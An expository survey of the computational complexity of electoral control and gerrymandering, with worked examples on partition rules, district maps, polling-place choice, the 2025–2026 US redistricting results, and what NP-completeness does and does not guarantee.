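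*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* extends these comparisons to seven rules: normalised range, Copeland, Llull, Schulze, ranked pairs, Bucklin and fallback. The 44 types form 946 pairs, but only 322 can be compared, because the two types in each of the other pairs take different inputs, such as a limit on how many voters the chair may add. The paper reports 64 new collapses and 1,901 new separations.

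Two types of control separate if at least one election allows one but not the other. Under plurality, for example, constructive voter partition with TE separates from the version with TP. The 36-voter election allowed control only under TE and the 55-voter election only under TP, so neither type covers all the cases of the other. The problems for two types that separate can still be equally difficult, since both may be NP-complete.

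More than half of the new separations follow from general theorems, and computer searches found examples for the rest. Bucklin, fallback and normalised range voting have only the seven collapses that hold for every rule, while Schulze voting has nine more.

The other 55 new collapses belong to ranked pairs. Researchers usually give this rule a fixed way to break ties, because finding the winners is NP-complete if every possible way of breaking ties counts. With fixed tie-breaking there is never more than one winner, so TE and TP have the same effect. The twelve partition types in the usual list are therefore only five different problems for ranked pairs. A tally out of 22 counts four of them twice and the fifth, destructive candidate partition, four times.

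## Equal sizes, many groups and voters who must stay together

The usual partition types let the chair make groups of any size, or even leave one group empty. One district could have three voters and the other the rest of a state. Erdélyi and colleagues used this example to argue that the model is far from most of the settings researchers use to justify it. Candidate partition has the same weakness, since the chair can put c alone in a group so that c reaches the final without facing an opponent. Very unequal groups are sometimes natural, as when three voters belong to one party and everyone else to another. For other settings, Erdélyi and colleagues proposed three changes: equal-sized groups, more than two groups, and blocks of voters whom the chair must keep together. The old model remains standard, and all the partition types in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types,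 with Applications to Concrete Systems* use it.

### Groups of equal size

Groups count as equal if their sizes differ by at most one. There is still a fast method for plurality with TE, but it can no longer start by putting all of c's supporters in the same group.

Suppose 14 voters choose among three candidates. Six rank them a > b > c, three rank them b > a > c, and five put c first. The unrestricted method puts c's five supporters in one group with three of a's. The second group contains a's other three supporters and b's three, so a and b tie there. The groups have eight and six voters, so one voter has to move to make them equal. If one of a's supporters moves, a wins the second group by four to three and then beats c in the final by nine to five. If one of c's supporters moves, c still wins the first group by four to three, and a and b still tie in the second.

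No equal split that keeps c's supporters together works here. Their group would have room for only two other voters, so the other group would have at least four supporters of a, enough to outvote b's three.

The algorithm therefore tries every possible number of c's supporters in the first group, combined with every useful result in the second. In the second group, an opponent whom c beats may win, two rivals may tie, or c may come first too. The last case needs a search because the chair can no longer leave all the voters together.

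For each combination, the algorithm places the supporters of the candidates involved, then adds as many other voters as it can to the first group while keeping c ahead. If that group is still too small, the combination fails. Otherwise, the algorithm moves those other voters to the second group one at a time, as long as the second group keeps its planned result, until the sizes match or no more can move. The number of combinations grows only polynomially.

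Erdélyi and colleagues found that constructive control by voter partition and by run-off partition has the same classification under plurality, approval and Condorcet voting when the groups must be equal in size. The chair may still lose power. For example, a chair splitting four or more candidates under approval voting with TE can no longer put everyone except c in one group. Candidate c must share a group with others and have more Yes votes than any of them. With ten candidates, at least four must have fewer Yes votes than c.

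### How a limit on size can make the problem harder

A weak Condorcet winner at least ties with every other candidate in pairwise contests, so an election can have several. If the voting rule elects all weak Condorcet winners and ties promote, meaning that all tied winners of a group advance, a chair who wants c to win alone needs to test only one run-off partition when group sizes are unrestricted. This partition puts c alone in one group and everyone else in the other. If c is not the only winner under it, some winner of the large group at least ties with c, and therefore with every candidate. That rival would also reach the final and be a winner there under any other split, so c could never win alone.

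Equal sizes rule out this split, and Erdélyi and colleagues proved that the problem is then NP-complete. Their proof uses Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing at most k points in a network so that every line has a chosen point at at least one of its ends. Vertex Cover remains NP-complete when exactly three lines meet at every point. The smallest such network is a triangular pyramid, with four corners and six edges. Any three corners cover all the edges, but any two miss the edge between the other two.

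The election has a candidate for each corner and each edge, the chair's candidate c, and some extra candidates to reach the required number. Every edge beats c, and c beats everyone else. Each corner beats the three edges that meet there, and all other contests are ties.

An edge in c's group would keep c out of the final, so all six edges must go in the other group. An edge that reached the final would also stop c, so that group needs enough corners to beat every edge. Without a size limit, the chair could put all four corners there. With equal groups, the number of extra candidates determines how many corners fit:

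| Extra candidates | Size of each group | Corners that fit beside the six edges | Can c win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | No |

For a larger network, the chair has to find a small vertex cover to fill the available places. The proof depends on several vertices advancing from the same group, so it does not carry over to Condorcet voting, where a group has at most one winner.

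A size limit can make the chair's problem harder because it keeps all the elections but removes some of the splits, possibly including the one that made the problem easy. Removing some elections could only make the problem easier, since a method that works for every election also works for the ones that remain.

Requiring equal group sizes can also make the chair's problem easier. Erdélyi and colleagues constructed an artificial voting rule under which the final can have a winner only if the two group sizes, divided by four, leave remainders of 0 and 2 or of 1 and 3. Equal groups leave the same remainder, so control is always impossible and the problem is trivial. Without the size requirement, the chair can meet the condition and then faces the NP-complete problem of voter partition under approval voting with TE.

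A chair might accept groups that are as nearly equal as possible. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, show that this does not help when the unrestricted partition problem is NP-complete. Any split that elects c, however uneven, solves the unrestricted problem, so a fast method that always came reasonably close to the most even such split would solve an NP-complete problem.

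### More than two groups

Extra groups can give the chair more power. In the 34-voter plurality election from the section on ties-eliminate, c had ten supporters, d seven and e three, and two groups were no longer enough once a had 17. With three groups, the chair can still elect c when a has 19:

| Group | Voters by first choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 c, 9 a | c goes forward |
| 2 | 7 d, 7 a | Nobody goes forward |
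| 3 | 3 e, 3 a | Nobody goes forward |

If a had a twentieth supporter, adding a fourth group would not help. To keep a out of the final, every group must include a rival with at least as many votes as a, and c must win a group by at least one vote. The three rivals would therefore need at least 21 supporters between them, but they have only 20.

Erdélyi and colleagues give an algorithm for plurality with TE when the number of groups is fixed. For each group, it tries every possible sole winner and every pair who might tie for first, with every possible number of votes. Each set of choices determines who reaches the final and how many supporters of each other candidate can go in each group. The algorithm then checks whether all the supporters fit and whether c wins the final.

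The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the number of groups is fixed, but each added group multiplies the work. With ten candidates and 100 voters, each group has up to 5,500 possibilities, which gives about 30 million combinations for two groups, 166 billion for three and more than 10^37 for ten. The 2014 paper left open how hard the problem is when the number of groups is part of the input.

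*The Cost of Failure* (Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the districts are fixed and a party chooses where each of its candidates stands.

### Voters who must stay together

A rule might forbid the chair from separating people who live in the same building, or members of a department who work in the same field. The voters in such a block may have different preferences. Under plurality with TE, requiring blocks to stay together makes constructive voter partition NP-complete, even though the chair has fewer splits to consider.

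The proof printed in the 2014 paper does not work, because in its election the chair can always win by putting every block that represents a set in c's group. Maushagen and Rothe gave a version in 2017 that does work. It uses Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the puzzle behind the hardness proofs for Condorcet and approval voting. For plurality, the six-item puzzle from that section becomes an election with 130 voters in nine blocks:

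| Block | First choices |
|---|---|
| Six blocks, one for each set | 2 for c, 2 for y, 1 for each of the set's three items |
| One mixed block | 4 for c, 9 for each of the six items |
| One block | 17 for x |
| One block | 13 for y |

Every voter who does not rank c first ranks c last. Only 16 voters rank c first, so c would lose a final against any other candidate and can win only if unopposed there.

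The block for x has 17 votes, more than c has in total, so it must go in the group that c does not win. Another candidate must tie with x there, and only y has enough supporters. y's own block has 13 votes, so y needs four more to tie. Each set block adds two, so exactly two set blocks must join y's block.

The other group then has four set blocks, which give c and y eight votes each. The chair needs the mixed block there to put c ahead, with 12 votes. Each item has 12 votes in this group, minus one for each of the two missing set blocks whose set contains it. Candidate c therefore wins only if the two missing sets together contain all six items. For example, c wins if {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} are missing, because every item then has 11 votes. If {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} are missing, items 5 and 6 still have 12 votes and tie with c.

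If the chair could move these 130 voters individually, c would pass the simple test for plurality with TE, and the chair could make c win. The leading rivals, y and x, have 25 and 17 first choices, and c's 16 supporters outnumber the gap of eight.

Maushagen and Rothe extended the result to every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for last. Their proof for destructive control is weaker because it holds only if the input gives the number of identical ballots instead of listing each one. It starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two lists with equal sums, and turns each number into a block of that many voters. That problem is hard only when the numbers are enormous compared with the space needed to write them down, so the election would need an enormous number of voters. If the input lists every ballot, a computer can work through the blocks and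 keep a table of the vote totals they could produce. With the proof's five candidates, that table grows only polynomially.

### Choosing groups before seeing the votes

A chair who has seen no ballots can still have considerable power. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) studies a chair who splits the candidates into equal halves and knows only the general pattern of the votes. In the model, the candidates are arranged in a circle, and each voter ranks them clockwise from a random starting point.

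To elect candidate 1 out of 30, the chair can put candidates 1 to 6 in one group and candidates 25 to 30 in the other, then assign the rest alternately, starting with 7 in the second group. Voters who start anywhere from 25 to 30 reach candidate 1 before anyone else in the first group. Together with those who start at 1, this gives candidate 1 the votes from seven of the 30 starting points, while nobody else in that group gets votes from more than two. Candidate 7 has the same advantage in the second group, but voters from 24 of the 30 starting points prefer 1 to 7 in the final.

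The chair can favour any other candidate by rotating this arrangement. In simulations with 51 voters and 30 candidates, there was a more than 91% chance that a single set of ballots would let the chair choose any of the 30 as the winner. De Santis and colleagues chose these preferences as an extreme case and do not suggest that real voters have them.

In other settings, the chair learns the votes one at a time. In *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) imagine a university admissions officer who chats with each professor at the door, works out how that person will vote, and immediately assigns them to one of two committees. The officer wants to know whether assigning the current professor to one of the committees can guarantee success however later professors vote, provided the officer also assigns them well.

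They proved that this problem is coNP-hard for plurality with TP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, a coNP-hard problem cannot belong to NP. A single successful split no longer proves that the answer is yes, because the chair needs a plan for every possible sequence of later votes.

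The proof again uses Hitting Set, but now the voters who have yet to arrive choose the items, and they work against the chair. In both groups, c and a rival w are tied for first, and each item is one vote behind. After the current voter, k more will arrive, and each can bring one item level with the leaders, whichever group the chair puts that voter in. If some k items hit every set, those voters can send exactly these items to the final, where w beats c by one vote. If no such k items exist, the chair can put all the remaining voters in the same group and c will win.

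The chair in this model wants a guaranteed result, which Hemaspaandra and colleagues acknowledge hostile voters can often make impossible. A real admissions officer might accept a good chance of success, and the proof does not show that this is hard to find.

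## Drawing districts: when the most groups won decides

Voter partition is only a loose model of gerrymandering, because its final round protects a majority in a way that real districts do not. Suppose there are two options and more than half of the voters prefer a to b. However the chair splits the voters, a has a majority in at least one group. Otherwise b would have at least half the votes in every group, and so at least half of all the votes. Option a therefore reaches the final and wins it, because everyone votes there. The chair needs a third candidate to defeat a majority this way.

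Elections by district are closer to a majority-of-groups rule, in which each group picks one option and the option picked by the most groups wins, with no final round. A minority of voters can win under this rule even when there are only two options.

### Winning with a quarter of the votes

Take 81 voters in nine districts of nine. A party needs five districts, and five votes are enough to win each one, so 25 votes can beat 56:

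| Districts | Votes for the party | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 5 in each | 4 in each | The party wins all five |
| Four | 0 in each | 9 in each | The party loses all four |
| Total | 25 | 56 | The party wins five of nine |

With g districts of s voters each, both odd numbers, the party must win (g + 1)/2 districts with at least (s + 1)/2 votes in each. The smallest number of votes that can win is therefore

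(g + 1)(s + 1)/4.

As a share of all voters, this is ¼(1 + 1/g)(1 + 1/s), which is 31% in the example and approaches 25% as the districts become larger and more numerous. Adding a third stage, in which nine such regions each cast one vote, lowers the requirement to 125 of 729 votes, or 17%. Each added stage halves the limit that the share approaches.

The bound depends on the districts being equal in size. If the chair could choose any sizes, five supporters could each have a district to themselves while the other 76 voters shared four districts, and five votes out of 81 would win.

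The chair in the example uses both packing and cracking. Packing puts opponents together in a few districts, which they win by far more votes than they need. Cracking spreads the remaining opponents across the other districts so that they narrowly lose each one. KIOS's *After California's vote to counter Trump, here's where redistricting stands* (2025) explains that mapmakers have used both techniques to dilute the votes of racial groups, which is illegal in the United States, but that gerrymandering for party advantage is legal in many states.

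A party with 40 of the 81 votes, still a minority, can use the same techniques to win eight of the nine districts, each by five votes to four.

### Where the voters live

This calculation assumes the chair can put any voter in any district. On a real map, districts usually have to be connected, which can make the bound unreachable.

Imagine nine towns in a three-by-three grid, with one voter in each, which the chair must divide into three connected districts of three towns. There are only ten ways to do this. The districts can be the three rows or the three columns, or one district can run along an edge of the grid while the other six towns form two L-shapes. The chair's party has four supporters and wants to win two districts:

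| Where the four supporters live | Maps on which the party wins two districts |
|---|---|
| In a two-by-two block in one corner | 4 of 10 |
| In the four corners | 2 of 10 |
| In the middle of each side | None |

If voters could be grouped regardless of where they live, a party's four supporters could always win two groups of three. When they live in the middle of the sides, every map puts two of them in one district and the other two in separate districts, so the party wins only one district.

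Larger grids have too many maps to check. A nine-by-nine grid can be divided into nine connected districts of nine squares in about 706 trillion ways, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^65 ways to split 81 voters into nine equal groups.

Clemens Puppe and Attila Tasnádi studied this problem in 2009. In their model, the chair builds a map from districts that satisfy geographical constraints and tries to win as many of them as possible. They proved the problem NP-complete and showed that simple packing and cracking does not generally give the best map. The difficulty can come from finding a legal map at all. For example, if the law lists the permitted districts and each contains three towns, finding a legal map is the Exact Cover by 3-Sets puzzle from earlier sections.

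Puppe and Tasnádi also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a map can give each party seats in proportion to its votes, so a mapmaker who wants to be fair faces the same obstacle.

### Maps as networks

In 2018, Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein replaced the list of permitted districts with a network. Each point is a town or precinct with its own votes, and lines join neighbours. The chair divides the network into k connected districts, and the chair's party must win more of them than any other party.

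The difficulty depends on the shape of the network and the number of parties. The easiest case is a row of n towns with two parties. Let best(i, j) be the largest number of districts the party can win when the first i towns form j districts. The last of these districts starts just after some town h, so

best(i, j) = the largest value, over all h < i, of best(h, j − 1) + win(h, i),

where win(h, i) is 1 if the party wins the district made up of towns h + 1 to i, and 0 otherwise. A computer can fill in this table from left to right in about kn² steps.

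With many parties, the method must also record how many districts each rival has won, so the table can become very large. Bentert, Koana and Niedermeier (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Gerrymandering Over Graphs* that the problem is NP-hard in this case, even when the towns lie in a row.

They also studied trees, which are networks without loops. On a tree, the problem takes polynomial time with two parties but becomes NP-hard with three. A method that works inwards from the ends of the branches has to keep track of an unfinished district. With two parties, it needs to record only the largest lead the chair's party can have in that district. With three, the party has a separate lead over each rival, and a plan that improves one lead may reduce the other.

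Loops in the road network can make the problem difficult even with two parties and two districts. Suppose two cities each have 12 voters, all for the opposition. Five villages have 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 voters, all for the chair's party. The only roads connect each village to both cities, and the chair cannot split a village.

The party has 26 votes to the opposition's 24 and wants to win both districts. If the two cities are in separate districts, the party needs 13 votes in each, so the chair must divide the villages into two groups with equal totals. The chair can do this by putting the villages with 5 and 8 votes in one city's district and those with 3, 4 and 6 in the other's. If both cities are in the same district, the party cannot win both districts, because even if the other district contained only one village, the party would have at most 23 votes against the cities' 24.

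Dividing a list of numbers into two equal totals is a standard NP-complete problem. *Parameterized Complexity of Gerrymandering* (2022) confirms that gerrymandering is NP-complete on networks of this general shape, with two districts and two candidates. But as with the blocks of voters in the previous section, this kind of hardness arises only when the numbers are enormous, and real precincts have at most thousands of voters.

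The difficulty also depends on the number of districts. Cutting any two of the 999 lines in a tree of 1,000 precincts leaves three connected districts, so there are 498,501 ways to draw them, and a computer can try them all. For ten districts there are more than 10^21 ways. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it with work that can grow very fast with one number, such as the number of districts k, but grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the input. *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs* (2023) reports such a method for towns in a row, with work that doubles for each added district. For trees in general, *Parameterized Complexity of Gerrymandering* gives strong evidence that no such method exists.

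Real maps are planar, meaning one can draw the network on paper without crossing lines. *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs* proves that the problem remains NP-complete on planar networks with two candidates. It also gives a fast method that comes within a constant factor of the best possible number of districts won, provided that every point has equal weight, the number of candidates is fixed and that best number is large enough.

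### Choosing where people vote

One possible safeguard is to send every voter to the nearest polling place instead of letting the chair draw the districts. Lewenberg, Lev and Rosenschein showed in 2017 that manipulation is still possible, because somebody has to choose which polling places to open.

Suppose nine people live along a road, one at each kilometre mark from 1 to 9, and those at 2, 3, 4 and 5 support the chair's party. With polling places at 2, 5 and 8, each place gets three voters and the party wins at 2 and 5. With polling places at 3, 8 and 9, all four supporters vote at 3, and the party wins only there.

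In the general model, the chair opens k of m possible polling places and wants the party to win at least a given number of them. Lewenberg and his co-authors proved that deciding whether the chair can do this is NP-complete with four parties. Trying every choice is practical only when k is small, because there are about 2.4 × 10^23 ways to choose 25 polling places out of 100.

*Manipulating Districts to Win Elections* (Eiben, Fomin and colleagues, 2020) gives a faster method for a fixed number of parties. Every set of polling places divides the map into regions, one around each place. The method guesses roughly √k places in a good solution that separate the map into two parts, each with between a third and two thirds of the solution's places, and then repeats the process on each part. The exponent in the running time grows with √k instead of k.

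Their hardness proof uses a grid of large cells in which the party must win one polling place per cell. Four groups of opponents live near the middle of each cell's sides, and the party's supporters live at its centre, outnumbering the cell's opponents by one. With four cells, the numbers are:

| Cell | Opponents at each side | Opponents in total | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
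| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 101 |
| 4 | 125 | 500 | 501 |

The party has only four more voters than the opposition overall, so it must win every polling place by exactly one vote. If the chosen places in two neighbouring cells do not line up, some opponents near the shared border will be closer to the place next door and will vote there. The group sizes grow so quickly that these shifts cannot cancel out. The chair must therefore choose places that line up across the whole grid, which is a puzzle known to be hard.

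Eiben and colleagues also proved that no method could improve substantially on the √k in the exponent unless the exponential time hypothesis was false. AI models disproved that hypothesis in October 2026, so whether a much faster method exists is open again. Eiben and colleagues' other main result, which does not depend on the hypothesis, is that the problem is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, even with two parties and when both k and the number of voters are small.

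### Moving the candidates when the lines are fixed

A party that cannot redraw the districts can still choose where its candidates stand. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne point to Lauren Boebert, who won re-election to the US House in 2024 by running in a different Colorado district, and to Nigel Farage, who won a seat in the British Parliament in 2024 after losing in several other constituencies.

If each district elects one person, the party can list the districts that each candidate would win and then use a standard matching algorithm to assign candidates to districts. Suppose x would win in district 1 or 2, y only in 1, and z in 2 or 3. The party has to put y in 1, which leaves 2 for x and 3 for z. Matching takes polynomial time, even if each move has a price and the party has a budget.

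Under plurality, the problem becomes NP-complete if a district can have two winners. The party may then put two of its candidates in the same district, where they take votes from each other. It therefore can no longer judge each candidate's chances separately and has to find pairs that tie for first place.

### Searching for good maps without finding the best one

A district map can partly succeed, since a party that could win at most ten districts will still be pleased with a map that wins nine. In a run-off partition, by contrast, a split either elects the chair's candidate or fails, which is why Bui and colleagues could rule out useful approximations for the hard cases.

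This makes local search effective. A program starts with any legal map, moves one precinct across a border, and checks that the districts are still connected and have nearly equal populations. If the party's expected number of seats rises or stays the same, the program keeps the change. It sometimes keeps a worse map to avoid getting stuck on a map that no single move improves.

Moving one precinct at a time is slow. Recombination, a method DeFord, Duchin and Solomon described in 2021, instead merges two neighbouring districts and redraws the border between them. The program picks a random tree that connects all the precincts in the merged area, then looks for a line in the tree whose removal leaves two parts with nearly equal populations. Both parts are automatically connected. After many repetitions, the map may look nothing like the original.

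In 2020, Cannon and colleagues used recombination to search for maps with as many districts as possible in which a minority group forms a majority. Their program makes a short burst of random changes, then starts the next burst from the best map found in the last one. It did better than a random walk that favoured improvements. The program becomes a tool for gerrymandering if the goal is changed to the number of seats a party would win. Neither version can prove that it has found the best map, but a legislature doesn't need such a proof.

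The same random changes can help detect a gerrymander. An analyst has the program draw thousands of legal maps without using voting data, then uses the real votes to count the seats each party would have won on each map. If the seat count under the official map is far outside the usual range, geography alone is unlikely to explain it.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) describes such a test of North Carolina's map, which had given Republicans ten of 13 seats. The political scientist Jowei Chen had a computer draw 3,000 maps using the state's non-partisan criteria. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the official map, and 77% would have elected three or four more. The majority still ruled that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

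Simply comparing seats with votes is less reliable. An Associated Press analysis, *AP analysis shows Texas and California redistricting efforts could mess with rare partisan balance* (WTOP, 2025), found that Democrats won 43 of California's 52 House seats in 2024, about six more than expected from their share of the vote, even though an independent commission had drawn the map. In Texas, where Republican legislators had drawn the districts, Republicans won nearly two more seats than expected. A party with a modest lead everywhere will win every district on any map, so a large surplus of seats does not prove that anyone drew the map to produce it.

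Sampling also has weaknesses. The usual range depends on the rules the analyst gives the program, so a map may look unusual because it meets a legal requirement missing from those rules. A legislature can also run the sampler and choose the most favourable map within the usual range.

### The American redistricting of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their US House districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Republican-led states to do so early, and some Democratic-led states responded. According to WTOP's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats up to six from new maps in California and Utah.

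Courts and voters stopped some of the most ambitious plans. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Redistricting Vote Boosts House Democrats’ Majority Bid* (2026) reported that Virginians voted 51% to 49% for a redrawing that would have made Democrats the favourites in as many as ten of 11 districts. The state's Supreme Court struck it down. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* reports that Missouri could not use a Republican map aimed at one extra seat because voters had not approved it.

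The November 2026 election then went heavily against the Republicans. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) put the national House vote at 56% to 42% for the Democrats, who were heading for about 260 of the 435 seats. These are the results in some of the states with new maps:

| State | Who drew the map | Gain intended | Seats before | Seats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
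| Texas | Republican legislature | 5 Republican | 25 R, 13 D | 24 R, 14 D |
| North Carolina | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | 10 R, 4 D | 3 R, 11 D (two recounts pending) |
| Ohio | Mostly Republican commission | 2 Republican | 10 R, 5 D | 7 R, 8 D (one race uncalled) |
| Tennessee | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | 8 R, 1 D | 8 R, 1 D (one race uncalled) |
| California | Democratic legislature, with voters' approval | 5 Democratic | 9 R, 43 D | 4 R, 48 D (nine races uncalled) |

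The figures for Ohio and California are from the day after the election and include the seats where one party was the likely winner. In Utah, a judge had imposed a new map that was expected to give Democrats a seat in Salt Lake City, and they won it.

CBS News called several of the Republican maps "dummymanders", meaning gerrymanders that end up helping the other party. The risk follows from how a gerrymander works. Suppose a party has half the votes in a state and packs its opponents into districts where it gets only 25%. If it wants a share p in each of its own districts, the fraction of districts it can win is

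(0.50 − 0.25)/(p − 0.25).

In a state with 38 districts, such as Texas, this gives:

| Planned share in the party's own districts | Districts won | Fall in the party's vote that puts them all at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 35 | 2 points |
| 55% | 31 | 5 points |
| 60% | 27 | 10 points |

A map drawn to win more seats in the expected conditions loses them sooner if conditions change. The Texas mapmakers tried to leave a margin. Trump had carried every district drawn for a Republican by at least ten percentage points in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune's *How Texas Republicans’ redistricting bet on Latino voters came up short*. But many Latino voters who had moved towards Trump did not support Republicans for Congress in 2026. Republicans won only one of the five seats they targeted and lost two of their own.

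Democrats won about 53% of the House vote in Texas, but the map still gave them only 14 of the 38 seats. Seven Republicans won by less than five points, so a slightly larger swing could have changed the result considerably.

In North Carolina, the swing was large enough to decide which party won most of the seats. RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026) quotes a calculation by the election analyst Nathaniel Rakich, who found that if the Democrats' margin had been five points lower in every race, Republicans would have won ten of the 14 seats instead of three.

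Comparing seats before and after the election mixes the effect of the new map with that of the swing in votes. A better test is to apply the new votes to the old map. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, did this and concluded that Republicans won several more seats nationally than they would have under the 2024 maps. Before the election, the statistician Kosuke Imai told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that the party would do worse without the new districts. The test is imperfect because different candidates might have run, and different people might have voted, in the old districts.

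Wisconsin's legislature replaced a Republican-drawn map in 2024 after a court ruled it illegal. Democrats won the state Assembly in 2026 by 53 seats to 46. With the same votes on the old map, Republicans would have won by 61 to 38, according to an analysis described in Truthout's *Wisconsin's Former GOP Gerrymandered Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic "Blue Wave"*. Harvard's Election Law Clinic and the legal group Law Forward produced the analysis and used it to argue for a ban on partisan gerrymandering.

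The new congressional maps may matter more in a closer election. The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos told Axios that a narrow Democratic win in the national vote in 2028 "would almost certainly cost them the House" (*How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win*, 2026).

None of these mapmakers needed to solve an NP-complete problem exactly. Courts, state constitutions and referendums limited which maps they could use, and their worst mistakes came from mispredicting the votes, a difficulty the models leave out.

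## What NP-completeness does and does not promise

Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that resistance to control would protect real elections, perhaps even from a chair "armed with a large computer and perfect information". An NP-completeness proof protects an election only if four things are true:

1. In the worst case, no fast method finds a split that works.
2. Real elections resemble the worst case.
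3. The chair needs a method that is exact and works for every election.
4. A chair without such a method gives up.

The proofs show only that no fast method works for every election, and only if P and NP are different classes. Bartholdi and his co-authors wrote that they could not conclude that typical elections are hard to control because "we do not know what a typical election is". NP-completeness describes how the work grows as elections get larger, so it does not show that any particular election is hard. If elections have a maximum size, the problem is technically easy, because trying every split takes at most some fixed, though possibly enormous, number of steps. How large an election must be before the chair cannot find a split that works depends on the chair's equipment, and for someone with pencil and paper, a committee election may be large enough.

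The case that NP-completeness protects elections in practice rested on experience. People in many fields had found NP-complete problems extremely slow to solve unless they were small or specially structured, and cryptographers had based codes on this difficulty. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on the NP-complete problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke its basic version in 1982 with a polynomial-time method, because the code's lists had a hidden structure that made them easier than the worst case. Real elections are also often small or specially structured, so they may be easier to control than the worst case.

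### Few candidates

Suppose 60 voters choose among three candidates, with ten voters for each of the six possible rankings. There are 2^60 ways to assign the voters to two groups, more than a billion billion. But voters with identical ballots are interchangeable, so only 11^6 = 1,771,561 of these splits are distinct, and a computer can try them all in moments. With three candidates and n voters, there are at most (n + 1)^6 distinct splits, which is polynomial in n.

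Simple counting soon becomes impractical, because four candidates have 24 rankings, and ten voters for each would allow about 10^25 distinct splits. The chair can do better with an integer program, which is a list of linear conditions on unknown whole numbers. Under Condorcet voting, the chair first plans who should win each group and checks that c would win the resulting final. For each ranking r, let n_r be the number of voters who have it and x_r the number the chair puts in the first group. The conditions are:

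- Each x_r is between 0 and n_r.
- In the first group, the planned winner beats every rival. For each rival, the x_r for rankings that favour the winner must add up to at least one more than the x_r for rankings that favour the rival.
- The same holds in the second group for its planned winner, with n_r − x_r in place of x_r.

If the plan is for nobody to win a group, the program instead specifies, for each candidate, a rival who must do at least as well in that group. The number of plans depends only on the number of candidates.

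For example, let ten voters rank the candidates a > b > c, ten b > c > a and ten c > a > b. There is no Condorcet winner, but c beats a by 20 to 10, so the chair could plan for c to win the first group and a the second. If x, y and z are the numbers of voters with these three rankings in the first group, the plan needs

z > x + y and y + z > x + 10.

The first condition makes c beat b in the first group, the second makes a beat c in the second group, and the results of the other contests follow. One solution is x = 0, y = 1 and z = 10. In the first group, c beats b by ten to one and a by eleven to none. In the second group, a beats both rivals by ten to nine.

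Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time. The time depends on how many digits the numbers have, and the same election with 30 million voters has the same three unknowns and only slightly longer numbers. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) reports that fast methods also exist for Schulze and ranked-pairs voting, which are more complicated rules, when there are few candidates.

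These methods also have limits. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible rankings, although the program needs an unknown only for each ranking that some voter holds. Bui and colleagues warn that a method whose work doubles each time some number grows by one may be useless once that number reaches 100. If there are very few voters, the chair can try every split, so partitioning the voters can be hard only when there are many candidates and a fair number of voters. Political elections seldom have enough candidates, but an automated system that ranks thousands of web pages might.

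### Opinions along a line

Voters' opinions can also follow a pattern that makes control easier. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged along a line, such as from left to right in politics, so that each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Of two candidates on opposite sides of the favourite, a voter may prefer either one. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. It suits electorates that care mainly about one issue, such as taxes.

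Suppose 21 voters have single-peaked preferences over five candidates, who stand in the order a, b, c, d, e:

| Favourite | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| First group | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If the voters line up by favourite candidate, the middle voter's favourite, c, is the Condorcet winner. The middle voter and everyone to that voter's left form a majority that prefers c to any candidate further right. The same argument works for candidates further left.

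A chair who wants b to win can use the split in the table. Candidate b wins the first group and d wins the second, so c is eliminated. If three of c's five supporters prefer b to d, b wins the final by 11 to 10.

Even candidate a can win if a group without a Condorcet winner sends nobody to the next round. The chair puts a's three supporters in a group with two of b's, where a beats everyone else. In the other group, c and d tie at eight votes each and nobody wins. Candidate a is then unopposed, although 18 of the 21 voters prefer b to a.

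Control is therefore still possible when preferences are single-peaked, and a good split is easier to find. To predict which candidate wins a group, the chair needs only the number of voters in it with each favourite. In this election, the chair therefore has 3,456 combinations to check instead of about a million splits.

Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, turned this idea into a polynomial-time method for any number of candidates. It uses weak Condorcet winners, who at least tie with every rival. A group with an even number of voters has two middle voters, and its weak Condorcet winners are all the candidates from one middle voter's favourite to the other's. The method tries every pair of such stretches of the line, one for each group, and keeps those for which the chair's candidate would win the final. The two stretches have at most four endpoints,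 which divide the line into at most nine pieces: the endpoints and the gaps around them. Among voters whose favourites lie in the same piece, only the number sent to each group matters, so testing one split settles the result for every split with the same numbers.

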